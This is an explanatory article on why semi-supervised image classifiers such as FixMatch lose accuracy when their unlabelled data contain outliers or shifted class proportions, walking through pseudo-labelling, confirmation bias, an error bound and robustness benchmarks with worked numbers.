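# Why some semi-supervised image classifiers collapse when their data shift and others stay stable

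## What semi-supervised classifiers assume about their data

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on a small number of examples that people have labelled and a much larger number that nobody has. An image classifier might learn from a few hundred photographs labelled with what they show and many thousands without labels. This is useful when images are easier to collect than to label. *Fix-A-Step* (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, 2022), for example, sorts ultrasound images of the heart by the angle of view. A query to a hospital's records returns such images in bulk, and the paper's unlabelled pool has 353,500 of them, but a clinician with years of training can take minutes to label one.

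To find out whether the pool of unlabelled images helps, researchers compare the classifier with a supervised baseline, which is the same network trained on the labelled images alone. On SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from photographs, Huang and colleagues report that a baseline with 100 labelled examples per digit gets about 12% of test images wrong. The semi-supervised method FixMatch, which also uses the unlabelled images, gets less than 2.5% wrong.

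The measured benefit of unlabelled data depends on how good the baseline is. Samuli Laine and Timo Aila had reported that unlabelled data cut their error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 34.85% to 12.36%. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, reimplemented the method and gave the baseline the same thousand rounds of tuning as every semi-supervised competitor. Unlabelled data then cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain shrank from 22 percentage points to four, mostly because the baseline was better.

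### Pseudo-labels and consistency

Semi-supervised classifiers try to use the structure of unlabelled data to decide where to draw the boundary between classes. For example, if points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and only a handful are labelled, many different boundaries would separate the labelled points correctly. The unlabelled points make the crescents visible, so a boundary through the empty gap between them looks much more plausible than one that cuts through a crescent.

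Most methods for deep networks do so by adding a term to the training loss, the number that training pushes down:

total loss = loss on labelled images + λ × loss on unlabelled images

Here λ sets the weight of the unlabelled pool. The methods differ mainly in their unlabelled term, which is based mostly on two ideas.

One technique is pseudo-labelling, in which the network classifies an unlabelled image and training then treats the answer as though a person had written it. Many of these answers will be wrong, especially early on, so methods usually keep only those the network gives with high confidence. An image classifier produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become roughly 0.976, 0.018 and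 0.007. The largest, 0.976, is the network's confidence. A pseudo-label enters training only if its confidence reaches a set value, called the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the cat label is used. If the cat score had been 3, the confidence would have been about 0.84 and the image would have been left out of that training step.

Confidence in this sense is not the probability that the prediction is correct. The class scores must add up to one for any image, so a network whose only classes are cat, dog and horse has to divide the total among them even for a photograph of a truck, and it may give nearly all of it to one class.

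The other idea is consistency, which means that a prediction should stay the same when the image changes but its content does not. A mirrored photo of a cat, for example, still shows a cat. In the simplest version, the network processes the same unlabelled image twice, each time with a different random change, and the loss, which needs no label, grows with the squared difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities.

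Researchers call such changes augmentation and distinguish weak from strong forms. In *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), weak augmentation mirrors most kinds of image half of the time and shifts images by up to 12.5% in each direction. Strong augmentation applies randomly chosen distortions, for instance of colour or contrast, and then blanks out a patch. A person can usually still tell what the image shows, though with more effort. Many recent methods take the pseudo-label from the weakly augmented copy and train the network to give the same answer for the strongly augmented one.

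### One source for every image

All of this assumes that the labelled examples and the pool come from the same distribution. In the textbook setting, the labelled examples are random draws from a distribution p(x, y) of images x and their labels y, and the pool consists of further draws from it with the labels missing. The labelled points therefore lie on the same crescents as the pool.

In the usual benchmarks, labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution because researchers take a fully labelled dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and discard most of the labels. In practice, people collect the unlabelled images separately and with much less care, so the two sets may differ. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) add in *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* that inspecting the unlabelled images can't solve this, because it would take the labour that semi-supervised learning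 is supposed to save.

Three departures from the assumption matter most for image classifiers.

Label-distribution shift occurs when class frequencies differ between the labelled set and the unlabelled pool. Suppose a wildlife project labels 50 photographs of each species and takes its unlabelled images from automatic cameras in a forest, which photograph thousands of deer and a handful of lynxes. Every animal in the pool belongs to a known class, but the class proportions differ from those in the labelled set. If deer dominated both sets to the same degree, the data would be imbalanced but not shifted. Imbalance without shift still causes trouble, because most methods assume equal class sizes in both sets. *Geometric Regularization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning via Gaussian Feature Bridges* (2026) still describes this assumption as the norm.

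The pool can also contain classes that the labelled set lacks. Oliver and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to tell ten faces apart, has a few pictures of each, and adds a large collection of random faces. Hardly any of the new pictures will show one of the ten people. Such a pool is open-set data, and an image from outside the labelled classes is an outlier.

Finally, labels or images can be corrupt. A volunteer may label a husky as a wolf, and the classifier then trains on that label as if it were correct. Or the labelled photographs may be in colour while part of the unlabelled pool consists of greyscale scans, which show the right classes but have lost information.

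Real unlabeled datasets often combine several of these problems. Experiments nearly always test them one at a time, which makes causes easier to find but probably makes the results look clearer than they would be in practice.

### The 2018 experiment on mismatched classes

Oliver and colleagues, then at Google Brain, ran an experiment that showed the problem clearly. Earlier papers had compared methods across different networks, training schedules and codebases, so the team rebuilt the main methods of the time on a single mid-sized network, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers. These included pseudo-labelling and three versions of consistency training. The Π-Model compares predictions from two randomly altered passes of the same image. Mean Teacher takes its target from a running average of the network's past weights, which changes more slowly than the network itself. Virtual adversarial training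 (VAT) looks for the tiny change to the image that would most disturb the prediction and trains the network to resist it.

On matched data, every semi-supervised method had a lower error than the baseline. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest of the training images as the unlabelled pool, the baseline's error was 20.26%. The semi-supervised errors ranged from 17.78% for pseudo-labelling to 13.13% for VAT with an extra term that rewards confident predictions.

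The experimenters then deliberately mismatched the classes in the labelled and unlabelled data. The task was to distinguish the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse), with 400 labels for each, 2,400 in all. The unlabelled images always came from four classes, and the experimenters varied how many of those four were among the six. At 25% mismatch, one of the four was not an animal class. At 100%, the four classes were airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The experimenters ran each condition five times and compared it with a baseline trained without unlabelled images.

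Adding unlabelled images from the wrong classes could leave the classifier worse off than adding none. All the methods in the study suffered as the overlap shrank. Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Gujjar and Zhang (2022), in *AuxMix*, give error rates for the same animal task at full mismatch, and next to the matched results of 2018 they look like this:

| Method | Error, pool from the same ten classes | Error, six animals, pool without any animals |
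|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 20.26% | 22.47% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 25.94% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 26.81% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 26.19% |

The columns come from different tasks, so each result is mainly useful in comparison with the baseline in its own column. Mean Teacher loses about as much from a foreign pool (4.3 points) as it gains from a matched one (4.4 points), while pseudo-labelling loses more than it gains.

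Oliver and colleagues note that they reused the settings they had chosen on matched data without retuning them, so better settings might narrow the gap. A weight λ that suits a good pool is surely too high for a bad one. But someone with few labels and a pool of unknown quality would also struggle to tune the settings, so the untuned result may be more realistic than a tuned one.

Later experiments found the same pattern. Huang and colleagues repeated the animal task and saw several methods drop below the baseline as mismatch grew. Beyond 25% mismatch, the baseline matched or beat MixMatch, a popular method from 2019. Stronger methods also lost accuracy. Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues reported that FixMatch reached 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a matched pool, but 58.48% when 100,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a different collection, replaced the pool. The first figure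 comes from the original FixMatch work, so a difference in networks may explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all 37 points.

The cause of the harm is less certain, because adding foreign images to a pool of fixed size also removes useful ones. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute tests built this way in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*.

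### Collapse, stability and robustness

A method collapses when its accuracy falls below the supervised baseline as the data depart from what the method assumes. It is stable if its accuracy changes little across scenarios, whether that accuracy is high or low. It is robust if it is stable and its accuracy is at or above the supervised baseline in every scenario tested.

Results from He and colleagues show that a stable classifier can be less accurate than an unstable one. They trained on 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, kept the useful part of the unlabelled pool constant and added more and more images of unseen classes. The supervised baseline classified 61.7% of test images correctly. FreeMatch, a descendant of FixMatch, collapsed from 76.0% to 44.0%. Interpolation consistency training, an older method, stayed between 61.8% and 62.1%, which makes it stable and even robust, but it gained less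 than half a point from the unlabelled data. MTCF, which tries to detect outliers and leave them out, dropped from 77.2% to 69.2%. It fails the test of stability but was the most accurate of the three at every level of contamination, which makes it the best choice among them. A stability figure therefore means little without the supervised baseline for comparison.

The literature uses "robust" loosely. Guo, Zhou and Li (2022), in *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, come close to the strict sense. They require that corrupting the unlabeled pool change performance by less than the gap between semi-supervised and supervised training on clean data. A method that meets this condition and beats the supervised baseline with a clean pool will also beat it with a corrupt one. But they take the gap as an absolute value, so a method that was already worse than the baseline on clean data could pass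 too. He and colleagues call a method globally robust if the line through its accuracies does not slope down too steeply, regardless of the baseline.

"Collapse" has a second meaning. In *CoMatch*, Li, Xiong and Hoi (2020) use it for predictions that pile up in a few classes, which doesn't require comparison to a baseline. "Label corruption" is the easiest of these terms to misread. Guo, Zhou and Li use it to mean that the classes in the pool are very unequal in size, but most readers would take it to mean wrong labels.

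### Four methods and the problems behind them

Sohn and colleagues designed FixMatch in 2020 as a simpler alternative to increasingly complicated semi-supervised methods, aiming for high accuracy from very few labels with only pseudo-labelling and consistency. Later that year, Li and colleagues introduced CoMatch to counter confirmation bias, the tendency of a network that trains on its own pseudo-labels to accumulate its own mistakes. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) addresses unlabelled data that contain outliers, which FixMatch risks assigning to known classes. *Towards Realistic Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wei and Gan, 2023) introduced the adaptive consistency regularizer (ACR) for label-distribution shift, where the class frequencies in the unlabelled data are unknown and possibly the reverse of those in the labelled set. OpenMatch and ACR both incorporate FixMatch,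 and CoMatch keeps FixMatch's confidence threshold.

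## How FixMatch trains, and how its errors reinforce themselves

FixMatch comes first because the other three methods reuse parts of it. Each training step takes 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, computes one loss for each group and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce their sum. Sohn and colleagues run 2^20 (about a million) steps in their main experiments. For testing, they use a running average of the weights, which is steadier than the weights after any single step.

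### One training step

FixMatch uses ordinary supervised training on the labelled images. The network predicts class probabilities for a weakly augmented copy of each image, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.02 when that probability is 0.976, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 3.0 when it is 0.05, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a correct prediction made with low confidence.

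Each unlabelled image goes through four stages:

1. The network predicts class probabilities for a weakly augmented copy.
2. If the largest probability is below 0.95, the image adds nothing to the loss in this step.
3. Otherwise the class with the largest probability becomes the pseudo-label. Training treats it as certain, so a cat prediction of 0.96 turns into a plain "cat".
4. The network predicts class probabilities for a strongly augmented copy of the same image, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the pseudo-label.

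With H for cross-entropy, the loss for one step is

total loss = (1/64) Σ H(y, p(weak x)) + λ × (1/448) Σ [max q ≥ 0.95] × H(ŷ, p(strong u))

The first sum runs over the labelled images x with their labels y, and the second over the unlabelled images u. The prediction for the weak copy is q = p(weak u), and ŷ is the class where q is largest. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set λ to 1 on every dataset except ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where they set λ to 10 and the threshold to 0.7.

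Only the images that pass the threshold add to the second sum, but the sum is always divided by 448. If 45 of the 448 pass, the unlabelled term has about a tenth of the weight it would have if every image passed. Early in training few images pass, so the network learns mostly from the real labels, and the pool's influence grows as predictions become more confident. Many earlier methods raised λ on a schedule to get this effect, but Sohn and colleagues found the schedule unnecessary.

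FixMatch also depends on the contrast between the weakly and strongly augmented copies. When Sohn and colleagues took the pseudo-label from a strongly augmented copy, training diverged early. When they used weak augmentation for both copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy probably fell because two weakly augmented copies look nearly the same, so a network that is already confident about one learns little from the other except to become more confident. A strongly augmented copy is harder to recognise, so the network has to find other features that identify the class.

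Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold, using 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a matched pool:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images that pass | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

The pass rates were measured at the end of training, when almost every pseudo-label passes even a threshold of 0.95, so the threshold must do most of its filtering earlier. These results all come from one set of labelled images, so the 0.2-point difference between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 is probably noise. The 1.6-point difference between 0.25 and 0.95 is more convincing. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number.

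### How a wrong pseudo-label strengthens itself

A wrong pseudo-label is worse than a wasted training step. Suppose an unlabelled photo shows a dog, but the network gives its weak copy a cat probability of 0.96. The image passes the confidence threshold with the pseudo-label "cat". The network gives the strong copy a cat probability of only 0.60 and a dog probability of 0.35.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each class's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target. The target is 1 for the pseudo-label, cat, and 0 for every other class, so the derivative is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 for cat and 0.35 − 0 = 0.35 for dog. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. With the correct label, dog, the derivatives would be 0.60 for cat and −0.65 for dog, and training would lower the cat score and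 raise the dog score.

The weak copy goes through the same weights, so its cat probability will probably be higher than 0.96 the next time the image comes up, and it will pass the threshold again with the same wrong label. Similar photos, perhaps of other dogs curled up on sofas, also get higher cat probabilities. Some that were at 0.93 now cross the threshold, and the model starts training on them as cats too, which reinforces the error. Only the labelled images counteract this, and with four labelled dogs, there may be none that looks anything like the ones on the sofas.

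This feedback is called confirmation bias. Correct pseudo-labels reinforce themselves in the same way, which is why FixMatch can learn well from few labels. With 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the supervised baseline gets about 64% of test images wrong, while FixMatch gets 11% to 14% wrong, depending on the type of strong augmentation. But the loop amplifies the network's early predictions, right or wrong, so the result depends heavily on the random seed and the choice of labelled images. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled images, changing only the random seed, and the error ranged from 5.46% to 13.32%. The choice of labelled images can matter even more. With one labelled image per class, the most typical examples led to a median accuracy of 78%, while the least typical led to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

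In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) gave every unlabeled image a pseudo-label, with no confidence threshold, and updated the pseudo-labels after each pass through the data. The network's confidence in its predictions on the images it got wrong rose steeply during training.

With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, this naive version had an error of 52.44%, compared with 43.64% for a network trained on the labels alone. The comparison is rough because the two errors come from different held-out images and the labels-only network had stronger augmentation. Still, it suggests that a method's own mistakes can make it collapse even on a perfectly matched pool.

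Two changes together reduced the error to 13.68%. The first was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels (say, 70% cat and 30% truck) to discourage extreme confidence. The second was a rule that at least 16 of the 100 images in each batch be labelled. Without it, a batch would contain about one real label and 99 guesses. Either change on its own left the error above 30%. FixMatch has a similar safeguard because it fixes the share of labelled images in each batch at one in eight.

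FixMatch's main defence against wrong pseudo-labels is its confidence threshold, which only helps if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) points out that deep networks tend to be overconfident, so wrong pseudo-labels get past the 0.95 threshold and amplify the error. Its method adjusts confidence during training to match accuracy on held-out labelled images.

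The defence is weakest when labels are extremely scarce. In *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model*, David and Weinshall (2026) tested several descendants of FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with one labelled image for each of its 100 classes. One was FreeMatch, which adjusts its threshold during training, whereas FixMatch's threshold is fixed (*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026). FreeMatch reached 9.8% accuracy after 261 hours on a graphics processor. According to the training logs, wrong pseudo-labels often filled the set it selected for training within a few hundred steps and stayed there.

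David and Weinshall trained a small classifier on the same 100 labels and got 29.4% accuracy. This classifier had an advantage because it used image features that another network had already learned from the unlabelled images. In a fairer test, pseudo-labelling used the same features. It reached 27.2% with an adaptive threshold, slightly worse than the labels alone, and 30.4% with a fixed threshold tuned in its favour, slightly better. So when the features are good, the loop on its own seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, and most of the 20-point gap probably comes from having to learn the features through the loop as well. With two labels per class, FreeMatch did better than the small classifier, reaching 43.4% against 38.8%.

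### Outliers that pass the threshold

On a matched pool a pseudo-label can at least be right, but any pseudo-label for an outlier is wrong.

Suppose a pool contains 5,000 images of known classes and 5,000 outliers. If 80% of the known-class images and 20% of the outliers pass the threshold, the network trains on 4,000 pseudo-labels for known-class images and 1,000 for outliers. The outlier labels are all wrong, so 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong even if the network makes no mistakes on the known classes. In practice it makes some, and if 5% of the 4,000 were also wrong, 1,200 pseudo-labels would be wrong in total, or 24%.

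If the outlier pass rate rises to 40% and everything else stays the same, the outliers supply 2,000 of the 6,000 pseudo-labels, so 33% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Confirmation bias could well cause such a rise, since every outlier that passes trains the network to be more confident about similar images.

With equal numbers of known-class images and outliers, the share of wrong pseudo-labels depends only on the ratio between the rates at which the two groups pass the threshold. The share is the same when 80% of known-class images and 20% of outliers pass as when 40% and 10% do. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the share only if it removes a larger fraction of the passing outliers than of the passing known-class images. If it removes the same fraction of both, the network trains on fewer pseudo-labels of the same quality.

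### A bound on the harm

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, prove an upper bound on the error of a semi-supervised classifier whose pool differs from its labelled data. Simplified, it reads:

test error ≤ training error + sampling error + U × (pseudo-labeller's error) + U × θ × (M₁ + M₂)

U is the share of the total training weight given to unlabelled images, which is close to 1 when labels are few. The pseudo-labeller is the model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and its error includes its own sampling error. The last term concerns mismatched images. M₁ measures how badly they mislead the final classifier, and M₂ measures how badly they mislead the pseudo-labeller. Both combine three kinds of mismatch: images from unknown classes, images that have lost information, and other differences between the two distributions.

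The multiplier θ is the share of the unlabelled training weight that goes to mismatched images after selection. The number of mismatched images in the pool matters only through this weight. FixMatch gives every image that passes the threshold a weight of 1 and every other image a weight of 0. In the example above, outliers make up half of the pool, but θ is only 0.2. For pure outliers, the unknown-class parts of M₁ and M₂ each equal 1, so together they add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the bound. With an outlier pass rate of 40%, they would add 0.67. Without a threshold, they would add 1.0, and the bound would be useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

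The bound also includes a sampling error, which shrinks as the total training weight grows. A rule that throws out most of the pool therefore lowers θ but increases the sampling error. Sohn and colleagues measured the same trade-off between quality and quantity.

But the bound does not account for feedback. Jia and colleagues assume that the pseudo-labeller learns only from the labelled data and then labels the pool once. In FixMatch, the same network is both pseudo-labeller and classifier, so its wrong pseudo-labels change which images pass the confidence threshold later in training. The theorem treats θ as fixed, but it changes during training.

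The unknown-class term also treats all outliers alike. If the known classes are cat and dog, a wolf and a patch of random noise both count as 1. Their resemblance to those classes can affect the term only by changing how often they pass the confidence threshold.

An upper bound also shows only how bad the harm could be, not that it will occur. Jia and colleagues themselves found that mismatched images sometimes improved accuracy. The sampling terms depend on how flexible the family of classifiers is, and for a network with more than a million weights they are probably so large that the bound exceeds 1. The bound is best read as an explanation of which quantities matter and how they combine.

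FixMatch collapsed in an experiment that removed the labels of some CIFAR-10 classes and increased the share of images from these classes in the unlabeled pool. Its accuracy fell from 70.5% to a low of 47.9%, below the supervised baseline's 64.3%. The growing number of outliers and the shrinking number of useful images both contributed to the drop.

### C-Score and the claim of hidden collapse

The threshold's record against outliers would be easier to judge if someone measured what happens inside training. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, do this, and they claim that test accuracy can hide serious damage. They call the effect "accuracy masking" and the damage "hidden collapse". They use five measures:

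- **Pseudo-label entropy** is the average uncertainty of the predictions for unlabelled images. It is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class.
- **Class concentration** averages the predicted probabilities over a batch of unlabelled images and measures how far the result is from an even spread over the classes. For ten classes it runs from 0, when all classes are equally common, to 2.30, when every prediction goes to the same class.
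- **Semantic drift** compares, for each class, the average scores of the labelled images with the average scores of the unlabelled images that pass the threshold with that pseudo-label.
- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the change that the labelled loss asks for in the network's last layer and the change that the unlabelled loss asks for. A negative value means that they conflict.
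- **Filtration failure** is the outliers' pass rate divided by the pass rate of known-class images. Computing it requires knowing which images are outliers, so it is available only in experiments.

The main task is CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled images and 50,000 unlabelled images of the same ten classes. Chen and colleagues keep all of these images and add enough outliers to make up between 10% and 50% of the unlabelled pool, a share called the contamination ratio. Two of their six outlier sources, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, are sets of small photographs and count as near outliers. The far outliers are house-number digits (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), random noise and photographs of textures. The 5,640 texture images are only enough for a contamination ratio of 10%.

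STL-10 is an odd choice for an outlier source. Nine of its ten labelled classes are also in CIFAR-10 (STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs), so many of its pictures probably aren't outliers.

Four methods go through the tests, each with five random seeds. Besides FixMatch these are FlexMatch, SoftMatch, which replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight, and DS3L, which weights images by their similarity to the average of each class. The FixMatch results at the highest contamination ratio, with the standard deviation between seeds, are as follows:

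| Outliers added to the pool | Best test accuracy | Class concentration | Filtration failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% ± 4.3 | 0.143 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% ± 2.1 | 0.229 | 0.022 |
| STL-10 | 63.4% ± 5.9 | 0.151 | 0.020 |
| SVHN | 70.5% ± 5.6 | 0.552 | 0.028 |
| MNIST | 67.8% ± 2.5 | 0.495 | 0.016 |
| Random noise | 69.0% ± 3.5 | 0.482 | 0.011 |
| Textures (10% only) | 73.3% ± 4.5 | 0.178 | 0.039 |

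CIFAR-100 outliers lower FixMatch's accuracy by almost nine points. SVHN digits lower it by less than one point, but class concentration nearly quadruples. The SVHN result is the main evidence for hidden collapse, in which accuracy looks fine while predictions concentrate in a few classes.

The other methods behave in broadly the same way. The table below gives accuracy, with class concentration in brackets:

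| Method | No outliers | Half CIFAR-100 | Half SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3% (0.143) | 62.5% (0.229) | 70.5% (0.552) |
| FlexMatch | 79.2% (0.018) | 64.3% (0.052) | 69.4% (0.285) |
| SoftMatch | 72.7% (0.018) | 60.0% (0.059) | 68.8% (0.276) |
| DS3L | 72.5% (0.121) | 61.6% (0.281) | 70.2% (0.613) |

FlexMatch starts highest and loses the most, 14.9 points with CIFAR-100 outliers, but still finishes slightly ahead of the rest. It also loses almost ten points with SVHN outliers, even though they are obvious.

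Chen and colleagues repeated the SVHN test with FixMatch, using CIFAR-100 as the main task and 400 labels. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2% as the share of digits rose to half, and class concentration rose from 0.161 to 1.430.

The problem with this evidence is that class concentration averages over the predictions for *all* unlabelled images, including outliers that fail the threshold and never enter the loss. House-number digits look much more like each other than like any animal or vehicle, so a network that must spread its probability over ten wrong classes may well favour the same one or two for most digits.

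Suppose a network classifies every known-class image correctly, spreading them evenly over the ten classes, but calls every SVHN digit a ship. If digits make up half of the pool, the average prediction is 55% ship and 5% for each of the other classes, which gives a class concentration of 0.63. Chen and colleagues measured 0.552. The same calculation for 100 classes gives 1.64, also above the measured 1.430. The whole rise could therefore come from predictions about images outside the known classes, without the network getting any worse at classifying the known ones.

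Across the five sources that reach 50% contamination, FixMatch's concentration also rises least with CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which reduce accuracy the most, and rises most with SVHN, which reduces it the least. This makes sense if concentration mainly reflects how similar the outliers are to one another. CIFAR-100 has pictures of a hundred different things, which the network scatters over many classes. A practitioner could compute concentration without any labels, and it might help detect a pool full of digits, but it would barely rise for a pool full of the wrong animals.

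A fairer test of hidden damage would compute concentration only for the images that pass the threshold, or only for the known classes. Semantic drift comes closest to this because it ignores images that fail the threshold. For FixMatch, it barely changes, from 0.129 on the clean pool to 0.131 with SVHN and 0.139 with CIFAR-100. Gradient alignment is about zero everywhere, including on the clean pool, so it is uninformative.

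The accuracy figures may also miss declines after a network's peak, because Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy each run reached at any point in training. They average the other measures over the last ten epochs. The final accuracy would have been a better basis for a claim about hidden damage.

Chen and colleagues do not report a supervised baseline, which they would need to show a collapse in the strict sense. Sohn and colleagues' baseline reaches about 36% accuracy with 40 labels. Their training set-up differs, but the worst FixMatch result in *C-Score*, 62.5%, is so far above this that a collapse is very unlikely.

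With equal numbers of outliers and known-class images, a filtration ratio of 0.022 means that only about 2% of the images that pass are CIFAR-100 outliers, a tenth of the share in the worked example. It is surprising that so few could cause a nine-point drop. Many more may have passed earlier in training, since the ratio covers only the last ten epochs. Near outliers may also do more damage per image, because they resemble the classes that the network is learning to separate.

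The ratios may also be too low. In the run where random noise makes up 30% of the pool, the average entropy is only 0.139, so the noise images could average at most 0.46 even if the known-class images contributed nothing. An entropy that low requires a confidence of at least 0.83. The typical noise image would therefore need a confidence between about 0.83 and 0.95, with about 96% of the noise images below the threshold. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence. SoftMatch's ratio is 0.031 or 0.032 for all six sources, from photographs to pure noise, which also seems too uniform for a measure of how well a method distinguishes outliers.

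Outliers affect training even when the threshold rejects them, because they still take up places in the batch. When half of the pool is outliers, they fill about 224 of the 448 places, so the network sees the known-class images half as often, and the unlabelled term, which always divides by 448, loses about half of its weight. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably only a small part, because SVHN digits take up just as many places as CIFAR-100 images and reduce accuracy far less.

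The spread between seeds limits what these comparisons can establish. On the clean pool the standard deviation is 4.3 points, so the mean of five runs is uncertain by about two points. The nine-point loss with CIFAR-100 outliers is large enough to be real, but the 0.8-point loss with SVHN is consistent with no change or with a loss or gain of several points. At low contamination, far outliers even seem to help: FixMatch reaches 76.5% when random noise makes up 20% of the pool and 75.9% when MNIST digits make up 10%, compared with 71.3% on the clean pool. Five seeds are too few to tell whether this is luck or whether the extra images slightly reduce overconfidence.

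The clean FixMatch baseline in *C-Score* is also weak, with an error of 28.7%. *CGMatch* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 8.33% for FixMatch with the same network and 40 CIFAR-10 labels (standard deviation 1.41 points over three seeds). The main reason for the gap is probably that *C-Score* trained for only 51,200 steps, about a twentieth of the usual 2^20 used in *CGMatch*. A network that still gets more than a quarter of its test images wrong produces many wrong pseudo-labels even without outliers. With twenty times as many steps, it might recover from the near outliers, or confirmation bias might further entrench the errors they cause.

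## How stability across scenarios is measured

Many tests of semi-supervised methods on mismatched data use a single level of mismatch. This can mislead, because the best method with a few outliers may be among the worst with many. Two benchmarks measure accuracy at levels ranging from no mismatch to severe mismatch, then reduce the results to a few scores. Jia and colleagues introduced one in 2024, in the same paper as their error bound. He and colleagues introduced the other, RE-SSL, in 2025 to correct what they see as a flaw in how earlier tests add outliers. The scores mostly describe how much accuracy changes, not how high it is, and some of the published values do not match the printed formulas.

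### A curve of accuracy against mismatch

Jia and colleagues call the degree of mismatch t, which runs from 0 for a matched pool to 1. They train each method three times, with different random seeds, at each of t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then average the test accuracies at each value of t and join the six averages with straight lines. On the benchmark's website, they argue that testing at only one level does not distinguish a method's fit to that level from robustness in general.

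The outlier test on CIFAR-10 uses half of the classes, with 20 labelled images each, and takes outliers from the other classes. The pool has a fixed size, and t is the share of outliers in it. In the test with lost information, t is the share of images converted to greyscale.

The benchmark also covers text and tables of numbers, where t = 0.4 can mean either that 40% of the pool is mismatched or that all of it is moderately mismatched. In one test of the second kind, every record in the pool loses a fraction t of its columns. Jia and colleagues average over such tests and find that unknown classes and lost information lower accuracy more in the worst case (by 4.4 and 3.9 points) than other differences in distribution do (2.8 points). That ranking depends partly on how severe they made the mismatch at t = 1 in each test.

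They summarise each curve with six scores. Here A(t) is the accuracy at mismatch t, A′(t) is the slope of the curve there, and each integral runs from 0 to 1:

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | ∫ A(t) dt | Average accuracy if every level is equally likely |
| Expected accuracy | ∫ P(t) A(t) dt | Average accuracy if level t has probability density P(t) |
| Worst-case accuracy | min A(t) | Lowest point of the curve |
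| Expected variation magnitude | ∫ abs(A′(t)) dt | Total distance the curve travels up and down |
| Variation stability | ∫ (A′(t) − average slope)² dt | How unevenly the curve rises or falls |
| Robust correlation coefficient | correlation of A(t) with t | How closely the curve follows a straight line up or down |

The last two scores describe the shape of the curve, so a classifier can do well or badly on them regardless of how much accuracy it loses. When greyscale images replaced colour ones in the CIFAR-10 pool, SoftMatch's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 45.3%. Its variation stability was 0.009, where lower means steadier, because it lost accuracy at an almost constant rate. In the outlier test, pseudo-labelling and FixMatch had similar correlations (−0.973 and −0.933), although pseudo-labelling lost 3.2 points and FixMatch lost 22.6.

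The printed formula for the correlation also has an error. It uses 1 instead of ½ for the integral of t from 0 to 1, which puts a negative number under a square root. The published correlations all lie between −1 and 1, so Jia and colleagues evidently calculated them with the standard formula.

They then define two kinds of robustness:

expected robustness: |A(0) − expected accuracy| ≤ σ_E

worst-case robustness: |A(0) − worst-case accuracy| ≤ σ_W

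The smaller the σ a method satisfies, the more robust it is. In the outlier test, FixMatch's accuracy is 70.5% on the clean pool, 60.8% on average and 47.9% at worst, so its smallest possible σ_E is 0.097 and its smallest possible σ_W is 0.226.

A single t can describe only one kind of mismatch, while real pools often have several at once. Jia and colleagues point out that the computation needed for a full test grows exponentially with the number of kinds. Testing one kind at six levels with three seeds takes 18 training runs per method, while crossing three kinds at six levels each would take 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 648.

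### The fixed-pool objection

He and colleagues object to pools of fixed size, which most earlier studies of outliers also used. Suppose the pool always holds 25,000 images. At t = 0, all of them show known classes. At t = 0.6, 15,000 are outliers and only 10,000 show known classes, 60% fewer than before. If accuracy drops, the test can't show whether the outliers misled the network or the network just had fewer useful images to learn from.

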